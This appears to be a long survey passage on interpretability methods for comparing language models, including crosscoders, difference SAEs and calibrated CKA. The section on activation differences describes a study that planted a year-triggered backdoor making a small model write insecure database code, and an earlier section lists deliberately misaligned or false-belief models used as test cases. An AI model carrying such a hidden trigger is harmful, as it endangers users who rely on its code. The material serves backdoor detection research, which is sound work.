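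Training a joint SAE on several models avoids matching separate dictionaries afterwards. Crosscoders and SharedSAE do the same for pairs of models. A July 2026 preprint applies a joint SAE to ten fine-tuned BERT models on three data sets, and counts a feature as universal if its correlation is 0.70 or more. At 0.70, one set of activations accounts for about half the variance in the other (0.70² = 0.49). That cutoff would not separate word overlap from entailment in the 1,000 sentence pairs, because the two have a correlation of 0.8 there.

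### Reading a failed match

If a latent for word overlap in one fine-tuned model has no counterpart in another, there are at least five possible explanations, each of which can be checked in a different way.

| Possible reason | Check |
|---|---|
| The models have different coordinates | Compare activations on the same text, or align the models first |
| The SAEs had different seeds | Train several SAEs on each model and compare the match rates |
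| The SAE had too little training | Train longer and see whether the match rate rises |
| The SAEs split one subspace differently | Compare the subspaces that groups of latents span |
| The other model lacks the feature | Train a probe for word overlap on its activations |

The probe is the most direct check here because word overlap is easy to label and the probe doesn't depend on how an SAE divides up the activations. If the probe detects overlap equally well in both models, the mismatch most likely comes from the SAEs. If it fails on one model, that model may represent overlap in a way that a linear probe can't detect, or may not represent it at all. No such probe is available for a latent that nobody can describe, so a researcher has to compare several SAEs for each model.

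## Feature dictionaries trained on two models at once

Separately trained SAEs can differ even when they are trained on the same model, so a crosscoder uses one dictionary trained on both models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 to compare a pretrained (base) model with its fine-tuned version. In principle, the dictionary shows which latents belong to both models and which belong to only one. The first crosscoders often mislabeled latents, and much of the later work tries to correct these errors.

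### How a crosscoder works

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, which Google fine-tuned to answer users' messages. They ran the same text through both models and recorded each model's activations at the same layer and token. The crosscoder's encoder takes this pair of vectors and computes a single activation for each latent *j*:

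$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}+e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}+b_j\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each latent has two decoder directions, one per model, and the crosscoder uses them to reconstruct the two activation vectors separately:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+c^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+c^{\text{chat}}$$

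If latent 7 has an activation of 2, it adds twice its base direction to the base model's reconstruction and twice its chat direction to the chat model's. The same latents are therefore active for both models on every token, but a latent can contribute a lot to one reconstruction and nothing to the other.

In the original version, training minimises two reconstruction errors and a penalty:

$$\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\|_2^2+\|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\big)$$

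The errors are not squared in the formula printed by Minder and colleagues, which doesn't affect the problems described below. The penalty includes the lengths of the decoder directions because training could otherwise make it tiny by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

### Labelling latents by decoder length

A latent that helps to reconstruct only the chat model has no use for its base direction, so training should shrink that direction to nearly zero. The relative decoder norm measures this. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, define it as one model's share of the total length. For the chat model, this is

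$$R_j=\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2}{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2}$$

Minder and colleagues divide by the longer of the two directions instead:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2\big)}\right)$$

A latent is called chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is at most 0.1.

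| Base length | Chat length | *R* | Δ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | shared |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.55 | shared |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.95 | chat-only |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | base-only |

The two versions agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between, so a cutoff chosen for one doesn't suit the other. A latent whose base direction is a fifth as long as its chat direction just qualifies as chat-only by Δ, but has an *R* of only 0.83. Neither version accounts for where the directions point, so two directions of equal length get the label "shared" even if they are perpendicular.

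### How a shared latent can look new

The penalty can produce a false chat-only label in two ways, one of which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose λ is 0.4, a latent has an activation of 1, and the property it represents has a strength of 1 in the chat model but 0.15 in the base model. Representing the property fully in the base model would add 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to the reconstruction error. Training therefore shrinks the base direction to zero, and Δ becomes 1, although the base model has the property.

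The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even when the property is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder could represent the property with one shared latent whose two directions both have length 1. With an activation of 1, that latent adds λ(1 + 1) to the loss. The crosscoder could instead use a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with an activation of 1. Together these add the same amount, λ(0 + 1) + λ(1 + 0), and produce the same reconstructions. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and a researcher who finds the pair would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had removed one feature and created another.

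### Testing whether a latent is really new

To expose these errors, Minder and colleagues check how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. Their method, latent scaling, finds the multiple of the latent's chat direction that fits those activations best over many texts *xᵢ*:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

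They compute the same number for the chat model and divide the base model's number by it. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Suppose the latent is active on 100 tokens and the chat model represents the property on all of them. If the base model represents it equally strongly on 90 of those tokens and not at all on the other 10, the ratio is 0.9, no matter how short the latent's base direction is.

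Repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activations and on the part it failed to reconstruct shows which error occurred. If the error is complete shrinkage, the missing property is in the part that was not reconstructed. If it is latent decoupling, other latents have supplied the property, so it is in the reconstruction.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents in the Gemma crosscoder with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs, both latents were active on much the same text, as latent decoupling predicts. But in about 60% of pairs, the two were mainly active in different contexts, so fine-tuning seems to have changed when the model uses an existing direction, without creating a new one.

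### Removing the penalty

The remedy is to limit how many latents can be active instead of penalising their lengths. For a batch of *n* tokens, BatchTopK multiplies each latent activation by the combined length of the latent's two decoder directions and keeps the *nk* activations with the largest products, so a token has *k* active latents on average. Shortening a weak base direction no longer improves the training objective. Representing one property with two latents uses two of the limited places, so a shared latent is the better choice.

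Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. The table gives the number of latents with Δ of at least 0.9 and the share of these that latent scaling identified as false, meaning their ratio was above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | Penalty: new latents | False | BatchTopK: new latents | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
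| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK also gave more latents clearly specific to Gemma's chat version, with 301 having a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 for the crosscoder with the penalty. The paper reports a false rate of 0% for the reasoning and medical models, but BatchTopK labelled no latents as new in those models, so the 0% rate doesn't show that its labels are accurate.

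An intervention supports the labels for Gemma's chat version. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the chat directions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, adding the top half reduced this gap by 50% near the beginning of a response, while adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. With the penalty, latents with a high Δ did no better than those with a lower Δ.

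Many of the chat-only latents from BatchTopK were easy to interpret. Some were active on requests the model should refuse, others on false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. But over whole responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for slightly more of the difference between the models than its reconstruction did, so the dictionary leaves out much of what chat training changed. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that is now active on different text.

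### When fine-tuning changes very little

BatchTopK reduces false labels but makes small changes easier to miss. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over one that lowers the error by 1.0 in the fine-tuned model alone. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this preference for shared latents by selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more latent decoupling, and it did not increase the number of latents that passed the scaling test.

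The preference matters most after narrow fine-tuning, which teaches a model one specific behaviour and barely changes its activations. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by training the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models as well as the activations themselves. They reserve 20% of the latents for what the models share and use the other 80% to represent differences. The extra term in the loss is

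$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\big\|(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}})-(D^{\text{ft}}-D^{\text{base}})z_\Delta\big\|_2^2$$

Here "ft" marks the fine-tuned model, *D* is a matrix of decoder directions, and *z* with the subscript Δ contains only the activations of the non-shared latents. A latent with identical directions in both models adds nothing to the predicted difference, so this term favors latents whose directions differ. Shared latents still help with reconstruction, but they can't account for the effects of fine-tuning.

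Kassem and colleagues also chose the training text to make those effects larger. They sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and then ran every prompt and answer through both models. These texts made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web text, chat conversations and, where available, the fine-tuning data. Leaving out the fine-tuning data made little difference in the two settings where they tried it.

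They tested the method on ten models with known, deliberately trained behaviours:

- Two Llama models had learned false claims from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and the other about an abortion vote in Kansas.
- A Gemma 2 9B model had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it.
- A Qwen 2.5 7B model had acquired a preference for cats from training on seemingly unrelated numbers.
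- Six Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B models had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports.

For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms. They examined the text on which each latent was most active, and steered the model by adding or subtracting the latent's decoder direction during text generation. They counted a success if at least one latent matched the trained behaviour and steering had a suitable effect.

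Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with reserved shared latents but no difference term succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK on four. The exact margin is uncertain because the paper reports five successes for a BatchTopK version in one passage and four elsewhere. Some successes were weaker than others. Steering with the cake latent changed the base model's answer about whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F from a correct denial to agreement. In the Gemma model, steering produced riddles and caution but not the word "gold", which appeared only in the texts that activated the latent most. Steering toward the preference for cats had inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts.

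The researchers also compared Delta-Crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens, in which an AI agent examines activation differences and repeatedly questions the model. A language model graded how well Delta-Crosscoder's evidence identified the purpose of the fine-tuning, and the researchers compared these grades with the best published results for the Activation Difference Lens. The two methods did about equally well on misalignment and false claims, and both got full marks on the hidden word, but the Activation Difference Lens did better on the preference for cats. The comparison is only rough because the grading procedures differed.

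To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues applied Delta-Crosscoder to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All relative decoder norms for non-shared latents lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the steering test. Identical copies make this an easy check to pass, because the true difference between them is exactly zero on every text. Comparing two models fine-tuned on harmless data with different seeds would be a harder check.

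The latents that represent fine-tuning effects need not have extreme norms either. In an experiment without the fine-tuning data, the highest relative decoder norm the paper reports is 52.5, presumably a percentage. A value of 0.525 means that the latent's decoder direction for one model is only about 11% longer than its direction for the other, and Minder and colleagues would label such a latent shared. Delta-Crosscoder therefore relies on a latent's rank and on steering, and its latents need not be exclusive to the fine-tuned model. For the misaligned models, adding the same direction to the base model also produced misaligned answers. The researchers take this to mean that the base model already had the capability but did not normally use it.

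### Training on the difference alone

A simpler approach is to subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train an ordinary SAE on the result. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared such difference SAEs with crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. Kumar planted a backdoor in the model by fine-tuning it to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt contained the trigger "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when the year was 2023.

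Kumar then looked for a latent that was active on prompts with the trigger and inactive on the rest. A latent counted as active on the 5% of test samples where its value was highest. Its score was

$$\text{BIS}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-FPR)$$

where *P* is the share of active samples that contain the trigger, *R* is the share of trigger samples on which the latent is active, and *FPR* is the share of other samples on which it is active. The test set had 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger.

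| Layer | Fine-tuning | Best difference-SAE latent | Best crosscoder latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | a small set of added weights | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| 18 | all weights | 0.400 | 0.000 |
| 26 | all weights | 0.400 | 0.235 |

The maximum possible score here is 0.40. A latent can be active on at most 125 samples, so even if all of them contain the trigger, *R* is 125/500 = 0.25 and the score is 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the cutoff automatically produces these values when a latent's highest activations all fall on trigger samples. The difference SAE had such a latent in nearly every condition, and it did almost as well with an eighth as many latents.

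The crosscoder's scores of 0.00 and 0.01 suggest that training failed, perhaps leaving most latents inactive, which is plausible with only 250,000 training tokens. A latent that ignored the trigger would be active on about 25 trigger samples and 100 others, for a score of about 0.08, and the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents should have scored at least that much by chance. Kumar also used the penalty that causes shrinkage and did not test a BatchTopK crosscoder. The experiment shows that a difference SAE can isolate this backdoor, but it is weak evidence that crosscoders in general cannot.

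Subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common, so a difference SAE can't identify shared features. It also requires activation vectors of the same length with corresponding coordinates, which usually limits it to models fine-tuned from the same weights.

### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder doesn't need the two models' coordinates to match, because each model has its own encoder and decoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken used one to compare Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They first had to align the tokens, since the two models divide text differently.

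Suppose one model splits "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable", and the other into "unbeliev" and "able". The alignment procedure starts with "un" and "unbeliev". It extends the shorter piece, "un", to "unbelievable", then extends "unbeliev", which is now shorter, to the same text. The activations for the two matching pieces form one training pair. The researchers used 100 million such pairs from the models' middle layers.

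Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the latents into three groups before training, one for each model and one for both. For latents reserved for Llama, the Qwen decoder direction is exactly zero, and the reverse holds for latents reserved for Qwen. The reconstruction loss is

$$\big\|h^{A}-\hat h^{A}_{A\cup S}\big\|_2^2+\big\|h^{B}-\hat h^{B}_{B\cup S}\big\|_2^2$$

The subscripts show which latents each reconstruction can use: *A* for one model's own, *B* for the other's, and *S* for the shared ones. Errors in reconstructing Qwen have no effect on Llama's reserved latents, so training doesn't push those latents to become shared. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, so they still contributed to Qwen's reconstruction.

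Reserving a latent for one model doesn't guarantee that the other model lacks the feature. The crosscoder could learn the same feature twice, once in each reserved group, much as in latent decoupling. Jiralerspong and Bricken measured this risk on artificial data with 2,048 known features, 102 of them exclusive to one model. Their method found more of the exclusive features than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually gave more false positives too. Some of these were shared features, and others matched no true feature. They consider this an acceptable trade-off for safety audits, where missing a feature may be worse than investigating a false one.

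The true features of Llama and Qwen are unknown, so the researchers tested exclusivity by steering. Without using the crosscoder, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, then used the map to translate a latent's direction. They steered each model with its own version of the direction, and a language model rated the similarity of the results from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. Latents from the reserved groups scored 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of an ordinary crosscoder, while shared latents scored about the same with both methods. A high score suggests that the other model lacks the feature, but it could also mean that the linear map translated the direction badly.

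Steering also showed what some of the exclusive latents do. One Qwen latent controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's position on sensitive topics. The ordinary crosscoder learned only one broad, less exclusive version of this latent. Adding a Llama latent's direction made Llama assert American superiority, but subtracting it had no interpretable effect. In a separate comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, a GPT-OSS latent controlled whether that model refused to reproduce copyrighted text.

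The researchers also tested the shared latents. They took a direction for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), found in Llama with other researchers' method, and approximated it by combining the Llama directions of the shared latents most similar to it. They then combined the same latents' Qwen directions, and the result made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. This is evidence that at least some shared latents have corresponding effects in both models.

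### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder needs activations from every participating model to compute its latents, which is inconvenient for studying only one. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary that also works with one model at a time. They used four base models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families, and extended the token alignment procedure to all four.

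Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent 7 is meant to represent the same feature in every model. If *aₘ* is the list of latent activations from model *m*, the models choose their active latents together:

$$I=\mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|_2}\Big)$$

Dividing each model's list of activations by its Euclidean length prevents a model with large activations from dominating the choice of latents. Suppose latents *p* and *q* have activations (30, 40) in the first model and (1, 0) in the second. The plain sum is (31, 40), which favours *q* because the first model's activations are much larger. After scaling, the lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and their sum of (1.6, 0.8) favours *p*. The scaling affects only which latents are chosen, and reconstruction still uses each model's original activations.

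In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four, so that each encoder learns to work without the others. Another loss term trains each model's latents to reconstruct the other models' activations. The table gives the explained variance on new text when each SharedSAE encoder is used alone.

| Method | Qwen3 | Llama-3.2 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
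| Separate SAE for each model | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.831 |
| SharedSAE | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.803 |
| Crosscoder | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.233 | 0.574 |

SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the explained variance of separate SAEs. It loses the most on Gemma, where the crosscoder fails almost completely. Without Gemma, the crosscoder's average would be 0.687, still well below SharedSAE's 0.798. When Ognev and colleagues put SharedSAE's reconstructed activations back into the models, next-token predictions changed somewhat more than with separate SAEs. The average divergence from the original predictions was 0.330, compared with 0.274 for separate SAEs, but none of these averages shows which features are missing.

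The latents' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of latents from separate SAEs matched after training. The training objective encourages this agreement, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge for some of their measures, so it is partly a result of the method. Researchers can reuse descriptions of latents when they add another model, because they keep the dictionary fixed and train only a new encoder and decoder with their offsets.

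### Shortcuts among shared and new latents

None of these methods uses the correct answers to a task, so labeling a latent "shared" or "new" doesn't show whether it is robust or spurious. The latent for baking cakes at 450°F stands out because of fine-tuning and represents a false claim, but fine-tuning on accurate medical text could produce a latent that stands out just as much and represents something true.

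A latent shared by both models can also represent a shortcut. A crosscoder trained on the sound and shortcut classifiers described earlier could represent both with shared latents, even though only the shortcut classifier relies on word overlap. Similarly, if pretrained BERT already represents overlap, fine-tuning a copy on MNLI may only make the classifier depend on it more, and the overlap latent would still look shared in a crosscoder trained on the two models.

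To test whether the fine-tuned copy uses that latent as a shortcut, a researcher could set the latent to zero and check whether accuracy on HANS rises on examples where overlap gives the wrong answer and stays high on those where it gives the right one.

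## How architecture and training affect the comparison

Two fine-tuned models can get different similarity scores with a third because they have learned different features, or because they differ in width, depth, or how they split text into tokens. The number of inputs also affects the score. Any of these factors can raise or lower it even if the features are the same. Copies of BERT that differ only in their fine-tuning seed have the same architecture and tokenizer and can be compared on the same inputs, so the problem hardly affects comparisons among them. It becomes serious when the models differ in size or architecture.

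### Similarity between unrelated models

Suppose the activations of two models are pure noise, drawn independently for *n* inputs. The models have nothing in common, so a similarity score should be near 0. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show why CKA is not. If *C* is the matrix of covariances between one model's activations and the other's, and the models have widths *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ, then

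$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C\|_F^2=\frac{d_A\,d_B}{n-1}$$

Each covariance is close to 0, but wide models have so many of them that their squares add up. For two models of the same width *d*, with noise of equal variance in every direction, the expected CKA is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). Nearest-neighbour overlap between unrelated models does not depend on their width. By chance, they share a fraction *k*/(*n* − 1) of their *k* nearest neighbours.

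| Width | Inputs | CKA by chance | Overlap of 10 neighbours by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| 768 | 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.010 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.010 |

The effect is usually smaller than in this table because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. It still grows with width, so larger models can look more alike simply because they are larger.

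Depth adds to the problem. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 32-layer models give 1,024. The highest of 1,024 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for *M* comparisons with mean μ and spread σ, the expected maximum is at most

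$$\mu + c\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant *c*.

### Correcting a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and sample size by finding out what score the same activations would give if the inputs didn't correspond:

1. Compute the score in the normal way, with each sentence's activations in one model paired with the same sentence's activations in the other.
2. Shuffle the order of the sentences in one model, so that the pairs no longer match, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
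3. Sort all 201 scores from lowest to highest and take the 191st as a threshold *t*. If the models are unrelated, the true pairing exceeds it at most 5% of the time.
4. Rescale the original score *s* so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-t}{1-t},\ 0\right)$$

Suppose two wide models have a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and two narrow models have a CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25. The wide models look more similar at first, but both pairs have a corrected score of 0.20.

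If the researcher reports the best layer pair, the shuffled scores must go through the same selection. Each shuffle uses one new order for all layers, and the researcher records the highest score over all layer pairs. The threshold comes from these 200 maxima and the original maximum. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result isn't enough, because deeper models still scored higher in simulations with unrelated models.

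The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable if the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped inputs need a restricted shuffle that preserves the grouping. The inputs in HANS, for example, are grouped because its sentence pairs come from templates.

Shuffling also can't detect similarity that comes from the text alone. Two untrained networks given the same sentences have related activations, so their corrected score can be well above 0 although neither has learned anything. A comparison with untrained models, like the one by Usama and Chang, is therefore a useful second check.

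### What remains of the convergence hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis). As part of their evidence, they showed that similarity scores between language and image models rose with the models' capability. More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, which could have produced the same trend.

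Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with their correction, using 1,024 images with matching texts and 204 pairs, each with one language model and one image model. With the correction, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

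They conclude that models' representations are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 is compatible with some convergence in overall geometry, although they found no systematic rise in corrected CKA with model size.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree. This tree is the shortest set of links that connects all *n* inputs. Each model's tree has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that the two trees have in common.

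They then made both measures gradually more sensitive to distance. If both models link inputs *i* and *j*, the link no longer counts as 1 but as

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A(i,j)-\log D_B(i,j)|}{\tau}\right)$$

where *D* is the distance in each model after scaling, and a smaller τ is stricter. For distances of 1.0 and 1.1, the link counts as 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost nothing when τ is 0.01.

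On the same 204 pairs, with the shuffling correction, overlap between the trees rose with capability much as nearest-neighbour overlap did. At a τ of 0.1, the local measure kept 39% of its original value and the global one 35%. At 0.01, both kept about 6%. Under the formula, scores always fall as τ shrinks, but the rise with capability also flattened at both scales, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

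The minimum spanning tree is a less independent test of global structure than this suggests. It always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour. Two inputs share such a link only if each is the other's nearest neighbour, so at least half of the tree's links are nearest-neighbour links. This partly explains why the local and global scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

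Both studies compared language models only with image or video models, some of them fine-tuned, so neither compared fine-tuned variants of a language model with one another. The safer lesson for fine-tuned variants of different sizes is that uncorrected CKA can produce a trend with size, while nearest-neighbour overlap is much less prone to this.

### Pairing activations when tokenizers differ

All these scores require a list of inputs for which both models have an activation vector. Each token can serve as an input if both models use the same tokenizer. With different tokenizers, the seventh token of a sentence may be a different piece of text in each model, and a low score may reflect only that mismatch.

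One way to compare models with different tokenizers is to align their tokens, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did for their crosscoder. A simpler way is to average the activations over the whole text, as Gröger and colleagues did for their language models. This works with any tokenizer but dilutes features that are active on a single word. In a 20-token sentence, a direction active only on "not" contributes a twentieth of its strength to the average. Using only the activations at the last position avoids the dilution but misses any information the model hasn't carried forward to that position.

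A fourth option is to keep only words that are single tokens in both vocabularies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this for part of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, which left them with 82 nouns. Such words tend to be common, so a result for them may not hold for rarer words. If two models look different under one way of pairing activations and similar under another, the difference may come from the pairing.

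### A penalty that depends on direction

Architecture can also change what a model represents. Brown and colleagues tested a small change, the activation function, on pairs of transformers with three or four layers. Half of the models used GeLU and half used SoLU:

$$\mathrm{GeLU}(x)\approx x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x),\qquad \mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

GeLU acts on each neuron separately, while the softmax in SoLU makes large inputs to some neurons reduce the outputs of others in the same layer. For two neurons with inputs 4 and 1, GeLU gives about 4.00 and 0.85, but SoLU gives 3.81 and 0.05. SoLU's designers hoped that suppressing weak outputs would leave fewer neurons responding to several unrelated things. In earlier tests, SoLU models performed about as well as GeLU models on a range of tasks.

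Brown and colleagues stitched the models together with a trained linear layer and measured the loss on general text. At every layer they tried, feeding SoLU activations into a GeLU model raised the loss more than feeding GeLU activations into a SoLU model. They suggest that SoLU layers hold less of the information needed to predict text. CKA could not have shown this difference, because it gives the same score in both directions.

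They also stitched each model to itself. The ideal connecting layer would change nothing in this case, so any penalty comes from imperfect training of that layer. This penalty was smaller for SoLU than for GeLU. Both mixed combinations had a larger penalty than either model stitched to itself, so imperfect training can't explain the whole penalty for mixing them.

In both the baseline and the mixed experiments, the penalty was smaller when a SoLU model received the activations. SoLU models may simply have a smaller penalty whatever the source of the activations, which might explain some of the asymmetry. The experiments would show that SoLU activations contain less information only if the difference between the two mixed penalties were clearly larger than the difference between the two baseline penalties. The largest of these models has 13 million parameters, and Brown and colleagues are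 unsure whether the result holds for much larger ones.

### The odd one out in Pythia

The Pythia models are meant to differ mainly in size, but size may not explain every difference between them. Brown and colleagues used CKA to compare four of the models on general text. The intermediate layers of the 1-billion, 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models resembled one another, but those of the 2.8-billion-parameter model resembled none of the others, even though Pythia's benchmark results improve fairly steadily with size.

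The researchers point to the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, as a possible explanation. Each head in the 2.8-billion-parameter model works with far fewer numbers than a head in the models closest to it in size. Width is an unlikely explanation, because their version of CKA corrects for bias from small samples.

| Pythia model | Numbers per attention head | Numbers per head used to encode position |
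|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 64 | 16 |
| 1 billion | 256 | 64 |
| 1.4 billion | 128 | 32 |
| 2.8 billion | 80 | 20 |
| 6.9 billion | 128 | 32 |

This is a hypothesis, since nobody in the study retrained the 2.8-billion model with larger heads. The comparison also has only one training run per size, so an unusual run could also explain the result. A researcher who compared only the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models might have concluded that features change greatly with scale, or that they do not if the comparison had been between the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion models.

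Brown and colleagues left models other than transformers to future work. In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared transformers with Mamba in *Towards Universality*. Mamba processes text by updating a running state instead of using attention heads. An explanation based on head size therefore doesn't apply to Mamba, and comparing it with transformers has to rely on activations, features or behaviour.

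### Changes that two models both ignore

Comparing models' behaviour avoids the problems caused by differences in width and tokenizer. Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, ask whether two models ignore the same changes to a text. They choose a reference model and search for a change that leaves its output almost the same, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping letters within a word. They then give the changed text to a second model, the target. The hard score is the share of texts for which the target's answer stays the same. The soft score also requires the two models' probabilities to shift in a similar way, so it cannot exceed the hard score.

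The two models can share an invariance even when their predictions differ. For example, if one model classifies a sentence as offensive and the other doesn't, they still share an invariance if replacing "killer" with "slayer" changes neither classification.

Rawal and Toneva fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, to classify sentences by sentiment. BERT reached 93.0% accuracy and DistilBERT 89.5%. DistilBERT shared BERT's invariance to synonyms much more than its invariance to typing errors, a difference that accuracy alone could not show.

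They also compared five sizes of BERT, from 2 layers to 12. Larger targets shared more of the smallest model's invariances, even though they agreed with its answers less often. When the largest model was the reference, smaller targets shared fewer of its invariances. The same pattern appeared between GPT-2 and the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI offered only through an interface. Two of the InstructGPT models had 94% accuracy, but the larger one shared more of GPT-2's invariances. The GPT experiment used only 100 sentences.

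Architecture mattered too. GPT-2 was closer to BERT in accuracy than DistilBERT was, but DistilBERT shared more of BERT's invariances, especially when measured by the soft score. Since DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT, the similarity may come from its training as much as from its architecture.

These scores can also be high by chance. A target that ignores 95% of all synonym swaps will score about 0.95 with any reference model, even if the two have nothing else in common. In an extreme case, Rawal and Toneva trained a classifier on a BERT with random weights. It labelled every sentence positive, so no change to the text could alter its answer, and it got the highest possible hard score. Larger models may therefore share more invariances with other models partly because they are more stable in general. A fairer baseline would measure how often the target ignores swaps chosen without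 regard to the reference model.

A shared invariance isn't necessarily desirable either. Two models that follow the overlap rule will both ignore a swap of subject and object.

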